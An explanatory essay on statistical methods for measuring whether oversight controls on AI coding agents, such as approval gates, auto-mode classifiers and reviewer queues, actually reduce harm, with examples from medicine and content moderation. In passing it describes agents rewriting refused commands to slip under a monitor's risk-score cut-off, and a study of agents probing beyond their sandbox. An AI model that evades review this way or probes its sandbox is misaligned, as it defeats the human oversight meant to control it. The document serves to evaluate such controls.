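Fitting the model gives b₀ = 32, b₁ = −2, b₂ = 0 and b₃ = 0. Incidents were already falling by 2 a month before the gate was introduced, and they continued along the same line afterwards. This trend accounts for the entire 48% drop in average incidents, leaving no apparent effect of the gate.

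A rising trend can hide a real effect in the same way. If monthly incidents rise from 10 to 20 over six months, drop to 10 when a gate is added, and climb back to 20 over the next six, the averages before and after the gate are equal. The model would give b₂ = −12, because month 7 would have had 22 incidents without the gate instead of 10.

The last term counts time from the change because counting from the start of the study would alter the meaning of b₂. *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions* (2016), a useful tutorial by Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini, originally multiplied b₃ by time since the start of the study, and their 2020 *Corrigendum* fixed the equation. Suppose a gate starts in month 7 with no immediate effect, then reduces incidents by one more each month. The corrected model gives b₂ = 0 and b₃ = −1. The original gives b₂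 = +7, which a reader could easily take to mean that the gate caused seven extra incidents as soon as it started.

The tutorial's example is Italy's ban on smoking in public places, which began on 10 January 2005. Lopez Bernal and colleagues used 59 months of data on hospital admissions for acute coronary events, such as heart attacks, which ranged from 600 to 1,100 a month. Admissions fell by an estimated 11% after the ban, and adjusting for the seasons barely changed the estimate. They assumed an immediate drop and no change in slope, because earlier evidence suggested that the acute effects of smoke wear off quickly. They recommend choosing the expected pattern in advance, because an analyst who tries several patterns on the data is more likely to find an effect that is only chance.

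Few companies have nearly that much data on serious losses. A company with a million sessions a year and one serious loss per 10,000 sessions has about eight a month. With six months of data on each side of the change, fitting the trend gives the estimate of the immediate effect a margin of error of about six losses a month in either direction, roughly double the margin from subtracting one average from the other. The company could easily fail to detect the effect of a gate that cut losses from eight a month to four. Consecutive months also tend to resemble each other, and an analysis that ignores this will make the result look more precise than it is.

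Even a long series can't separate the effect of a control from that of something else that happened in the same month. In Italy, hospitals had been adopting a new test for heart damage, which could have changed how many heart attacks they recorded. Lopez Bernal and colleagues suggest adding a series that the intervention should not affect, or withdrawing the intervention to see whether the outcome returns to its earlier path. Amazon's reset was supposed to be temporary, so its end could provide the second kind of test. If the extra reviews prevented outages, outages should become more common once the reviews stop, unless the longer-term safeguards Amazon was preparing have replaced them.

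### Three studies of a surgical checklist

In 2008 the World Health Organization introduced a 19-item checklist for surgical teams. The team pauses at three points in an operation to confirm aloud details such as the patient's identity, allergies and antibiotics. Like an approval gate, the checklist interrupts skilled people at work and does little if they answer without thinking.

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared 3,733 patients before the checklist with 3,955 after it, at eight hospitals in eight countries. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) made the same comparison for more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals, after the province required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist. *Effect of the World Health Organization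 Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues) reports a stepped-wedge trial in Norway that introduced the checklist to five surgical specialties at two hospitals in random order.

| Study | Complications before and after | Deaths before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Haynes and colleagues | 11.0% → 7.0% | 1.5% → 0.8% |
| Urbach and colleagues | 3.86% → 3.82% | 0.71% → 0.65% |
| Haugen and colleagues | 19.9% → 11.5% | 1.6% → 1.0% |

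The studies defined and recorded complications differently, so only the changes are comparable.

Haynes and colleagues knew that a trend could explain their result. They kept the study under a year and argued that outcomes were unlikely to improve so much on their own in that time. They could not randomise operating rooms within a hospital, because staff who used the checklist in one room would have used it in others. They also considered the Hawthorne effect, in which people do better because they know someone is watching. Complications fell by similar amounts whether or not a researcher was in the operating room, but staff in the unobserved rooms still knew about the study.

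Results from one of the eight hospitals give some reason for doubt. In 94% of operations, its staff already carried out all six safety steps that the researchers measured, and that share did not change. Yet complications there fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Unmeasured parts of the checklist, such as team briefings, may have caused the improvement, but there may also have been another cause.

Surgical checklists may still reduce deaths despite the Ontario result. The 95% confidence interval for the odds of death runs from a 20% reduction to a 3% increase, which includes a worthwhile benefit but not the near-halving reported in 2009. Urbach and colleagues had no comparison group either, but they point out that surgical outcomes tend to improve over time, which would normally make a checklist look more effective than it is.

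The hospitals may not have used the checklist properly. They reported using it in at least 98% of operations after June 2010, but Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health doubted that figure in comments covered by The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*. In the 2009 study, each hospital had a local leader, training, and feedback on its own weaknesses, whereas Ontario did not require formal team training. A company that orders every team to use an approval gate and then counts clicks on "approve" could similarly overestimate how much reviewing takes place.

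Urbach and colleagues also show that results from a single hospital can easily mislead. Complications fell significantly at six of the Ontario hospitals and rose significantly at three. Chance alone would produce a significant rise or fall at about five of the 101 hospitals. If only the six hospitals where complications fell had published their results, the checklist would have appeared to work.

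The Norwegian trial is the strongest evidence of the three that the checklist itself reduces complications, because each specialty started using it at a randomly chosen time. The reported fall in complications of 8.4 percentage points, to 11.5%, is somewhat overstated because it counts only the 2,263 operations with a complete checklist. Including all 3,083 operations after the introduction, the fall was 7.5 points. Orthopaedic operations also made up 33% of the comparison group but 55% of the operations with a complete checklist. After Haugen and colleagues adjusted for specialty, time and other differences, the odds of a complication were still 1.84 times as high without the checklist (95% confidence interval 1.27 to 2.65). But the trial randomised only five specialties, which is very few, and the fall in deaths could easily be due to chance.

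Scotland introduced the checklist nationally between 2008 and 2010, and *Reducing surgical mortality in Scotland* (2019) examined its effect with an interrupted time series of hospital admissions from 2000 to 2014. According to a review, *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, surgical mortality fell by 0.003 percentage points a year before the introduction, 0.069 during it and 0.019 afterwards. Patients who did not have surgery showed no such improvement, which makes a general improvement in hospital care a less likely explanation. But the checklist was part of a wider national safety programme, so the study can't show how much of the improvement the checklist caused.

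### Infections that were already falling

England's Matching Michigan programme shows how convincing a trend can look without a comparison group. To reduce bloodstream infections from central lines, which are tubes placed in a large vein, it copied a programme that had been followed by a dramatic fall in infections in Michigan. More than 200 intensive care units joined between 2009 and 2011. The infection rate in adult units fell by 60%, according to *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England*, although units varied widely in how they detected and reported infections.

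The units joined the programme in four successive groups, so those already taking part could be compared with those still waiting. Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues (2013) report in *Explaining Matching Michigan* that infections fell as fast in the waiting units as in the participating ones. Infections that patients acquired outside intensive care, which the programme did not target, were falling at the same rate too. A before-and-after study of the participating units alone would have made the programme look like a great success.

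Dixon-Woods and colleagues observed 17 of the participating units to find out why the programme added so little. One unit transformed its practices, five stepped up work they had already begun, and 11 changed little. The health service had been promoting nearly the same procedures since 2007, and some staff saw the programme as another order from above. Because of that earlier campaign, the waiting units did not show what care was like without any precautions.

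The procedures may still work. Dixon-Woods and colleagues cite a later randomised trial in which hospitals using the Michigan programme improved faster than the general trend. A company could also get a disappointing result from an official approval gate if most of its teams had already adopted their own.

### Comparing one change with another

If some groups get a control and others do not, a researcher can subtract the change in one from the change in the other. This is called difference-in-differences. In the following invented example, the figures are serious losses per 10,000 sessions:

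| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that get the gate | 12 | 7 | −5 |
| Teams that do not | 8 | 6 | −2 |
| Difference | 4 | 1 | −3 |

Losses fell by 2 in the teams without the gate, so the researcher assumes they would also have fallen by 2 in the teams with the gate, from 12 to 10. They actually fell to 7, so the gate's estimated effect is −3 losses. The teams with the gate started with more losses, but this alone does not bias the result, because the method compares each group with its own past.

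The method depends on the parallel-trends assumption, that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the control. In general,

estimate = true effect + (trend in the gated group − trend in the other group),

where both trends are what would have happened without the gate. Researchers usually check whether the groups moved together in earlier months. If they did, the assumption is more believable, but something could still have affected only one group after the change. Regression to the mean would do so if the company gave the gate to teams that had just had a bad quarter.

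The assumption can fail even when a new model reduces losses by the same proportion in both groups. Suppose the gate does nothing, but a new model cuts losses by a quarter everywhere. Losses fall from 12 to 9 in the group with the gate and from 8 to 6 in the group without it, so the method wrongly gives an effect of −1. Comparing percentage changes would solve this, but only if the model does reduce losses by the same proportion in both groups. The researcher should choose the scale beforehand.

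*How to study improvement interventions* warns that researchers often choose comparison groups by superficial features such as size. In a test of agent oversight, two teams of 50 developers could be a poor match if one maintains a payments database and the other builds prototypes.

As in a stepped-wedge trial, a different bias arises when groups adopt a control at different dates and its effect changes with time. Suppose losses would stay at 20 per 10,000 sessions without a control. The control prevents 2 of them in a group's first month and 6 in its second, as people learn to use it:

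| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early group, starts in month 2 | 20 | 18 | 14 |
| Late group, starts in month 3 | 20 | 20 | 18 |

From month 1 to month 2, the early group's losses fall by 2 and the late group's don't change, so comparing the groups gives the correct estimate of −2. From month 2 to month 3, the late group's losses fall by 2, while those of the early group, which already has the control, fall by 4. Using the early group as the comparison therefore makes the control appear to cause 2 extra losses. A standard regression with a constant for each group and each month averages the two comparisons and estimates an effect of zero, even though the control prevented losses in every month it was used.

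The remedy is again to estimate a separate effect for each month of use, comparing each group only with groups that have not yet adopted the control. In the example, nobody can estimate the effect in the second month of use this way, because the late group has also adopted the control by then.

### When Anthropic changed the default

When a vendor changes a default setting, the change can serve as a natural experiment, an event that assigns people to different conditions without a researcher's involvement. Developers who seek out automated review probably differ from those who don't, but a new default also changes the setting for people who never chose one.

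On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. It stayed optional for Enterprise customers and for people using Claude through the API or other companies' cloud platforms. Anthropic planned to switch these customers too within about a month, but in an update of 22 October it was still promising to email Enterprise administrators before the change. For at least two months, only some customers had the new default. A difference-in-differences study could compare the change in serious losses among Team customers with the change among Enterprise customers.

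Enterprise customers are a usable comparison, but not a very good one, because they may have been changing at a different pace from other customers. A large company might adopt new models or give agents access to live systems on its own timetable, while individual subscribers do so as soon as they can. Enterprise customers may also have more valuable systems or stricter security, but this doesn't matter much if the differences stay constant. Team customers are probably closer to Enterprise customers than Pro subscribers are, and the comparison would be more convincing between organisations of similar size doing similar work.

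The comparison group was also free to adopt auto mode early. Administrators could make it the default through managed settings, as Garner Health did for all 550 of its employees. Nothing changed for Team customers whose administrators had already set a default. If the switch raised the share of sessions using auto mode by 45 percentage points on Team plans, while the share on Enterprise plans rose by 10 points without it, the difference between the two increases would be only 35 points. The study would then need about eight times as many sessions as a comparison between full use and none.

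On 7 August Anthropic also stopped charging subscribers on the affected plans for the extra tokens the classifier uses, and it planned to do the same for the remaining customers when their default changed. A study could therefore estimate the combined effect of making the classifier free and turning it on by default, but not the effect of each change separately.

A researcher with access to the data should first compare monthly losses on the two kinds of plan from, say, January to July. If the gap between them was already narrowing or widening, the August comparison is suspect. The researcher can also rerun the analysis as if the default had changed in May. If it finds an "effect" in May, it would probably have found one in August whatever the control did. Choosing at random which organisations switched first would have avoided most of these doubts.

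### When the model changes every few months

Italy's heart attack data covered almost five years, during which people's heart health and habits changed slowly. Coding agents can change faster, because a vendor may replace the model several times a year, and each replacement can change how often the agent proposes something dangerous. If a new model arrives in the same month as a gate, even a long series of data won't separate their effects.

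The ability to detect harm can also change over time, so recorded harm can rise or fall even if actual harm stays the same. For example, a monitor may catch a smaller share of a new model's mistakes than it caught of the old model's.

People's habits change at a similar speed. In June 2026, about half of Claude Code's command-line users had a rule that let some shell commands run without manual approval, and Anthropic says this share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. At that rate, it would reach about three quarters by December. Manual approval would then cover much less than in June, so even a correct estimate of what automated review adds to manual approval could be out of date within months.

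A control can also change the work an agent does. Anthropic says auto mode lets the agent run for longer without interruption. Suppose a typical session grows from 40 actions to 120, while the chance of a serious loss per action halves. Losses per session would rise by 50%, even though each action is safer. An analyst who measured only losses per session would conclude that auto mode made things worse. Counting losses per completed task would help, as long as the tasks have not become more ambitious.

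An evaluator can compare only the few weeks before and after a control changes, so that the model and the work have little time to shift. This suits a large vendor, which has many losses to count. With 10 million sessions a week and one serious loss in every 10,000, it would have about 4,000 losses in the four weeks before the change. A 10% reduction would prevent about 400 in the next four weeks, while chance would typically move the difference between the two periods by only about 90. A company with eight losses a month would have to wait much longer to detect the same reduction, and by then it may be using a different model.

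Keeping some teams without the control and giving every team the same model on the same day can improve the comparison. Switching the control off and on several times, if that is safe, can also help, since a new model is unlikely to arrive each time by coincidence. But a four-week comparison can only show a control's early effects. It will miss approval fatigue that takes months to develop, or developers gradually giving the agent riskier work because they trust the reviewer.

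## Comparing users, risk-score cut-offs and reviewers

A company can compare people who use a control with people who don't over the same few weeks, so that a new model reaches both groups at about the same time. But people who choose the control may differ from those who don't, which can confound the comparison. Anthropic has published a comparison of this kind for auto mode.

### Harm in real Claude Code sessions

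Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, using only accounts that had opted in to data use. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A severity of 7 meant something like deleting rows from a production database. Harm rated 7 or above that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of manually approved sessions, compared with 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. The rate was higher with manual approval at every severity level tested.

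This comparison looks at harm in real work, unlike the experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Anthropic says the results suggest that auto mode leads to fewer harmful actions than manual approval. That may be true, but the figures can't establish it because users chose their mode and Anthropic counted only flagged sessions.

Auto mode was optional until August, so a user or an administrator had chosen it for every auto mode session in the comparison. The choice often depends on the work. Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes infrastructure changes by hand, which steers dangerous work towards manual approval. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer uses auto mode for all his own coding but switches back to approving each step when the work affects other teams.

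Manual approval could look more harmful than auto mode just because people use it more often on live systems. Suppose the two are equally safe, and under both, serious harm occurs in 20 of every 10,000 sessions on live systems and 2 of every 10,000 other sessions. If live systems make up 45% of manual sessions and 10% of auto mode sessions, the overall rates are 10.1 and 3.8 per 10,000. Manual approval then looks 2.7 times as harmful, close to the ratio of 2.6 that Anthropic found.

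Selection could also have hidden part of a real benefit. New users let Claude Code approve actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so more often, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. If experienced users also attempt more dangerous tasks, auto mode would look worse than it is.

A session can also change mode partway through, because auto mode returns to manual approval after repeated blocks. Anthropic does not say how it classified these sessions. If it counted them as manual, some of auto mode's most problematic sessions raised the figure for manual approval. Classifying each session by its starting mode would avoid this.

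### When only flagged sessions count

Even if users had chosen their mode by tossing a coin, the two percentages could differ because the pipeline flagged more sessions in one mode. Here is an invented example in which both modes cause exactly the same harm:

| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Sessions with serious harm, all flagged | 63 | 63 |
| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 2,625 |
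| Share of flagged sessions with serious harm | 6.3% | 2.4% |
| Serious harm per 10,000 sessions | 6.3 | 6.3 |

The auto mode percentage is lower only because the pipeline flagged more harmless sessions. This could happen if, for example, a blocked action makes the pipeline more likely to flag a session, since auto mode blocks more actions than people do. Anthropic does not say what triggers a flag.

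In general,

share of flagged sessions with harm = rate of harm × share of harmful sessions flagged / share of all sessions flagged.

Anthropic published only the left side. The bias could also be in the opposite direction. If both modes had the same number of sessions but the pipeline flagged twice as many under manual approval, there would be 126 harmful flagged sessions under manual approval for every 24 in auto mode. The true gap would then be larger than the gap between the percentages.

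Anthropic could solve the flagging problem by publishing the number of sessions in each mode and the number flagged, and by grading a random sample of the unflagged ones. An analyst could then estimate the rate of harm per session in each mode, but users would still have chosen their own mode. To adjust for that choice, the analyst would need to know what kind of work each session involved, which systems the agent could reach, how experienced the user was, and how often the user had losses before adopting auto mode. Randomly assigning the default would be better, because the records may not show why someone chose a mode.

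### Imitating a trial with existing records

An analyst who has such records but no randomisation can still plan the analysis like a trial. In target trial emulation, the analyst writes the protocol of the trial they would like to run, then follows it as closely as the data allow. Hansford, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies*, explain the method for medicine. For auto mode, the protocol might look like this:

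| Element | Rule applied to the records |
|---|---|
| Eligibility | Developers who used only manual approval for the past 60 days, with an agent that can reach a live system |
| Options compared | Start the week's first session in auto mode, or start it with manual approval |
| Common starting point | The beginning of that session |
| Assignment | Adjustment for type of work, experience and past losses, in place of randomisation |
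| Follow-up | 90 days, even if the developer changes mode again |
| Outcome | Serious losses found by checking backups |

The analyst can repeat the protocol every week, so a developer who stays with manual approval one week can enter again the next. The analyst then pools the weekly comparisons, adjusting for developers who appear in more than one.

The common starting point prevents an error that is easy to make with agents. Suppose an analyst counts a session as reviewed if the user switched auto mode on at any time during it. An agent that deletes the database in the tenth minute will often end the session before the user can switch, so the loss counts against manual approval. A session counts as reviewed only if it lasts until the user switches. Epidemiologists call the period before the switch immortal time, because nobody in the treated group could have died during it.

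Immortal time can create very large false effects. Hansford and colleagues describe a study in which people who had taken statins for more than four years had 77% lower odds of lung cancer than people who had not. To count as a long-term user, a person had to stay alive and well enough to keep taking the drug. Other researchers emulated a series of trials comparing people who started statins with people who did not, and found a hazard ratio for cancer of 1.02 (95% confidence interval 0.99 to 1.05), which agrees with randomised trials.

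Requiring 60 days of manual approval before entry also excludes people who have already been using auto mode for months, a group that leaves out anyone who gave it up after a bad accident. Early studies of hormone therapy made a similar comparison, between existing users and non-users, and the therapy appeared to protect against heart disease. A randomised trial then found that it raised the risk. When researchers reanalysed the same observational data, comparing women starting the therapy with women not starting it, they also found a raised risk.

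The analyst then has to adjust for measured differences between the groups, for example by inverse-probability weighting, which Murray and Hernán used to adjust for adherence. In the example of live systems, with equal numbers of sessions in each mode, 10 of every 55 live sessions use auto mode, so each live auto-mode session counts as 55 / 10 = 5.5 sessions. After weighting, live work makes up 27.5% of both groups, and both have 6.95 serious harms per 10,000 sessions. The false gap disappears because the groups differed only in type of work, which the records included.

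### An outcome that the control cannot affect

The analyst can look for leftover confounding by repeating the analysis on a negative control outcome. According to *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026), the treatment (here, the oversight control) must not cause this outcome, and the outcome must be open to the same biases as the outcome of interest.

*Double Negative Control Inference in Test-Negative Design Studies of Vaccine Effectiveness* describes a well-known example in which older people vaccinated against flu went to hospital less often during the flu season than unvaccinated people. The association was virtually the same before the season began, when the vaccine could not have helped, which suggests that healthier people were more likely to get vaccinated.

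For auto mode, a suitable outcome might be damage from commands that developers type themselves. The reviewer doesn't check those commands, but careless habits and access to live systems would make this damage more common, as they would damage by the agent. If auto mode users also have far less of this damage, they were probably at lower risk to begin with.

An outcome that neither manual approval nor auto mode prevents could be used to test for unequal flagging. *Detection bias and the role of negative control outcomes* says that this outcome should be detected in the same way as the harm being studied. Suppose the safety pipeline can flag sessions in which the user pasted a password into a prompt. If it flags these much more often in one mode than in the other among similar users, it may be checking that mode's sessions more closely.

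Finding no difference is only partly reassuring. *Negative controls*, a paper on the method's limits, warns that two biases may cancel each other out, and that a difference may come from a bias other than confounding. Developers who save time with auto mode might also type fewer commands, which would make the outcome invalid as a check.

### How often emulations agree with trials

*Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared 106 emulations with the medical trials they imitated. The correlation between their results was 0.58 overall and 0.83 among the 62 emulations that matched their trial's design more closely, for example by using similar comparison treatments and recording outcomes reliably. On average, the emulations were as favourable to the treatment as the trials, but an individual emulation's result could differ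 substantially from its trial's.

These figures are probably optimistic for agent controls. Of the 106 emulations, 99 concerned drugs, and Wang and colleagues excluded behavioural and educational programmes because they are hard to standardise and measure. An approval gate is more like those programmes than a drug, because its effect depends on what people do with it.

There is also no trial of an agent control to compare an emulation with. *Integrating RCTs, RWD, and AI/ML* (2025) notes that when the RCT-DUPLICATE project emulated 32 drug trials, the decisive check was the trial itself, which isn't available if no one has run a trial. One good trial of auto mode would therefore also show how far to trust emulations of similar controls.

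### Following 200 agents as they work

Epidemiologists have begun to apply their methods to AI agents. *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?* (Jiang and Colditz, 2026) followed 200 agents built on nine models. Each agent worked through the same 18 data-analysis tasks in a sandbox, for a total of 3,600 task runs.

Jiang and Colditz studied whether "curiosity" leads to "probing". An agent was curious if it opened a file in its task folder that the task did not need. It probed if it went beyond its assignment, for example by looking outside the folder, inspecting the machine or trying something the sandbox blocked. Agents were curious in 23% of tasks and probed in 18%. Within a task, an agent's odds of probing were 1.96 times as high if it had already been curious as if it had not (95% confidence interval 1.08 to 3.55). Jiang and Colditz adjusted for the model, the task and how many commands the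 agent had already run.

The study avoids several of the errors described above. Every agent started with a fresh history, and the study counted curiosity only if it came before the probing. A human reviewer checked 50 randomly chosen tasks and agreed with the automatic scoring on all of them.

Jiang and Colditz estimate that preventing curiosity could avert a quarter of probing events (confidence interval 5% to 38%), if the association is causal. That is very uncertain, because an agent that meets a confusing error early in a task may open extra files and then search the rest of the machine, and the error would explain both. Adjusting for the task does not remove this confounding, since two agents can have different problems with the same task. The lower end of the interval is also close to no association.

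The study did not test a runtime control, since curiosity is a behavior of the agents themselves. Probing is also at most a surrogate for harm. Jiang and Colditz suggest limiting which files an agent can open, but an agent that can't open a file might search elsewhere for the same information and probe more.

They compare the problem to smoking, which researchers could not assign to people. They also argue that an agent told to be curious would show obedience, not curiosity. This is a good reason to observe curiosity rather than assign it, but a company can test whether limiting file access helps by randomising the limit, without instructing the agent. In a sandbox, such an experiment requires few resources and harms nobody. Cohort studies are more useful for live work, where a company may have records of many behaviours but no randomisation.

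### Just above and just below a cut-off

Some monitors give each action a risk score and hold it for review if the score reaches a cut-off, such as 70 on a scale of 0 to 100. Actions that score 69 and 70 should be almost equally dangerous, but only those at 70 go to review. If harm drops suddenly at the cut-off, review is the likely reason. This method, called regression discontinuity, depends much less than other comparisons on knowing why people or agents behave as they do.

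In practice the rule is rarely perfect. A user's settings may let some high-scoring actions skip review, and some low-scoring ones may reach a reviewer because they match another rule. The analyst then uses a "fuzzy" version:

effect of review at the cut-off = (harm just above − harm just below) / (share reviewed just above − share reviewed just below).

If crossing the risk-score cut-off of 70 raises the share of actions reviewed from 5% to 85% and lowers serious harm from 30 to 22 per 10,000 actions, the estimated effect of review is −8 / 0.8 = −10 per 10,000 actions. This calculation assumes that crossing the cut-off affects harm only through review, as the complier average causal effect in a trial assumes that assignment affects outcomes only through treatment. The assumption would fail if the system also alerted the user at 70.

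The analyst also has to decide how far from the cut-off to look. A wide band contains more actions, but those at its two ends may differ in how dangerous they are. Analysts usually fit a line on each side, giving more weight to actions near the cut-off, and measure the gap between the two lines at the cut-off.

Even then, the method needs a lot of data. If 1 in 1,000 borderline actions causes serious harm without review, detecting whether review halves that rate takes about 47,000 actions on each side of the cut-off. If each side of the band holds 0.5% of all actions, the company needs at least 9.4 million actions in total, and more if the rule is fuzzy. The company also needs to have saved the risk scores, which it can't do if the reviewer returns only "allow" or "block".

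### Facebook's deleted comments

Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, used this method on an automated control. Their dataset contained 412 million public comments that 1.3 million adult US Facebook users posted between June and August 2022. A classifier scored each comment for violence and incitement. Facebook generally hid a comment if its score passed one cut-off, and deleted it and warned its author if the score passed a higher one.

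The researchers took the first comment by each user, or in each thread, that scored within five percentage points of a cut-off. They counted all later comments, and measured rule-breaking by how many of these Facebook hid or deleted. The estimates therefore use far fewer than 412 million comments. For example, the seven-day estimates for first-time offenders use about 162,000 users.

| Effect of deleting a comment | Average just below the cut-off | Estimated change (95% confidence interval) |
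|---|---|---|
| Rule-breaking by first-time offenders over 7 days | 0.23 | −0.12 (−0.15 to −0.08) |
| Posts and comments by first-time offenders over 7 days | 13 | −4.6 (−6.0 to −3.1) |
| Later rule-breaking in threads with up to 20 comments | 1.5 | −0.95 (−1.59 to −0.30) |
| Later comments in threads with up to 20 comments | 27.7 | −13.2 (−21.2 to −5.1) |

By deleting comments, Facebook roughly halved later rule-breaking by first-time offenders. In short threads, deletion also reduced rule-breaking by other users. It had no clear effect in longer threads, and hiding comments had no clear effect in any of these cases.

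Horta Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that deletion deterred people from breaking the rules for longer than it deterred them from posting. After 28 days, the effect on rule-breaking was still clear, but the estimated effect on posting had shrunk to about 2 fewer posts and comments. The interval for that estimate runs from 10 fewer to 6 more, so it's uncertain whether posting had recovered.

The researchers also ran the analysis on each user's and thread's activity before the comment was posted. Deletion could not have affected that activity, so it served as a negative control outcome. They found no significant jump at the cut-off.

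The study is a useful template for testing controls on agents, but its result doesn't carry over to them, because a warning can make a person reconsider, whereas an agent may not remember a refusal in its next session. The researchers also used moderated comments as a surrogate for harm and did not measure harm to the people who read them. Facebook already hid comments below the deletion cut-off, so the results compare deletion with hiding and may understate the effect of deletion compared with doing nothing.

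### Borderline actions and repeated attempts

A regression discontinuity measures the effect of review only on actions near the cut-off. An attempt to wipe a live database might score 98, and comparing actions that score 69 and 70 does not show how much harm review prevents at that level. If review prevents little harm at 70 but a great deal at 98, a company that treats the result as an average would underrate its reviewer. But a company deciding whether to lower the cut-off from 70 to 68 needs the effect near the cut-off.

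Agents can also bias the comparison by rewriting actions that reviewers refuse. Suppose an agent proposes a deletion that scores 72, the reviewer refuses it, and the agent rewrites the command so that it scores 69 and runs without review. If the rewritten command destroys data, the analyst will count the loss among the unreviewed actions just below the cut-off. This makes review look better than it is, because review failed to prevent the loss, which should be counted under the action that scored 72.

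Repeated attempts often show up in the distribution of scores. If about 1,000 actions a month get each score from 60 to 80, except that 1,400 get 69, the extra 400 are probably rewritten versions of refused actions. The McCrary test is the standard check for such a jump in the number of cases at the cut-off. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found none, which is unsurprising because Facebook users couldn't see their scores. An agent that receives a refusal with reasons has much more information to use in rewriting the action.

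The analyst can reduce the problem by using only the first action in each session that scores near the cut-off and counting all the harm from then until the session ends. Any harm from a successful second attempt then correctly counts against review. This does not help if the agent has learned from earlier sessions or from training which commands score just under 70. First attempts would then bunch just below the cut-off too, and the analyst should abandon the comparison.

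### Chance assignment to a strict or lenient reviewer

When several people review an agent's requests, some are stricter than others. If chance decides who gets which request, the differences between reviewers work like a small trial. Economists have used the same idea to study judges, doctors and patent examiners. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár (2025), in *Leniency Designs*, explain it with two patent examiners who receive applications by the toss of a coin. For two reviewers of agent actions, the formula is

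effect of blocking an action = (harm under the strict reviewer − harm under the lenient reviewer) / (share the strict reviewer blocks − share the lenient reviewer blocks).

Suppose the strict reviewer blocks 12% of requests and the lenient one 4%. Serious harm follows 14 of every 10,000 requests that go to the strict reviewer and 22 of every 10,000 that go to the lenient one. Dividing the difference in harm rates by the difference in block rates gives −0.0008 / 0.08 = −0.01, so every 100 extra blocks prevent one case of serious harm. The company can weigh that harm against 100 interruptions. The result covers only requests that the strict reviewer would block and the lenient one would allow, since the choice of reviewer makes no difference to the rest.

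The formula depends on four assumptions:

- Chance decides which reviewer gets a request. A rota may be close enough, but not if the most experienced reviewer takes the alarming cases.
- The reviewer affects harm only by blocking or allowing. A strict reviewer who also advises developers to make backups would violate this, as would one who takes an hour to answer.
- The reviewers block clearly different shares of requests, because otherwise the formula divides by almost nothing.
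- The strict reviewer would block everything that the lenient one would block. *A Sharp Test for the Judge Leniency Design* (2024) states the equivalent for courts, that a lenient judge would release any defendant whom a stricter judge would release.

The last assumption is doubtful for human reviewers, because they differ in skill as well as strictness. *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, 2019) found that skill could explain 39% of the variation in radiologists' decisions about pneumonia. Chan's *Selection with Skills* reports that the radiologists who diagnosed the disease more often also missed it more often. Less skilled radiologists apparently made up for their uncertainty by diagnosing more patients.

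A nervous reviewer who can't tell which commands are dangerous may behave in the same way. Suppose they block 12% of requests, mostly harmless ones, and serious harm follows 24 of every 10,000 requests. A skilled colleague blocks only 4%, all of them dangerous, and serious harm follows 16 of every 10,000. The formula gives +0.01, which would mean that every 100 extra blocks cause one case of serious harm, but the difference actually comes from the reviewers' skill. Chan and colleagues warn that ignoring skill can make results of this kind highly misleading.

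With automated reviewers, a company can ensure that the assumption holds. It can use one model to score every action and randomly assign each session to block actions that score above 60 or only those above 80. Given the same request, the strict setting blocks everything the lenient one does. The result covers actions that score between 60 and 80, a wider range than a comparison at a single cut-off. The company should assign whole sessions rather than individual actions, because an agent refused under one setting could otherwise try again under the other.

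In a large team of human reviewers, each person may handle only a few requests. If a reviewer has handled only five, one command that anybody would have blocked raises that reviewer's blocking rate by 20 percentage points. The measured strictness then partly reflects how dangerous the requests were, which brings back the confounding that random assignment was supposed to remove. As a rule of thumb, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues estimate the remaining bias by dividing the bias of the naive comparison by the F statistic, which measures how strongly the reviewer's identity predicts blocking. With an F of 4, about a quarter of the bias remains.

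One recommended method measures a reviewer's strictness for each request from that reviewer's decisions on all other requests, and compares only reviewers who could have received the same request, such as those on the same shift. A reanalysis that applied this method to a study of patents granted to startups confirmed the study's main finding, but the size and precision of the estimates changed.

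### A random place in the review queue

A company whose agents trigger 1,000 alerts a day may have enough staff to review only 300. It will normally start with the most alarming ones, so the reviewed and unreviewed cases differ in how dangerous they are even before the review. Choosing the 300 at random would make the two groups comparable but would leave many of the worst cases unreviewed.

*Learning Treatment Effects during Resource Allocation via Priority-Queue Randomization* (Lee, Sundberg and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compromise for public services with waiting lists, such as housing. The service assigns each applicant to a queue at random, but gives people in greater need a higher probability of joining the fast one. Staff serve the fast queue first and take people within each queue in order of arrival.

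An alert about an agent might have a 90% chance of joining the fast queue if it is high-risk, 50% if it is medium-risk and 10% if it is low-risk. The analyst compares alerts with the same risk level that landed in different queues. Suppose staff review 90% of medium-risk alerts in the fast queue and 30% in the slow queue, and serious harm follows 120 of every 10,000 medium-risk alerts in the fast queue and 180 of every 10,000 in the slow queue. Dividing the difference in harm by the difference in review rates gives −60 / 0.6 = −100, so review prevents 100 serious harms per 10,000 medium-risk alerts that staff would review in the fast queue but not in the slow one.

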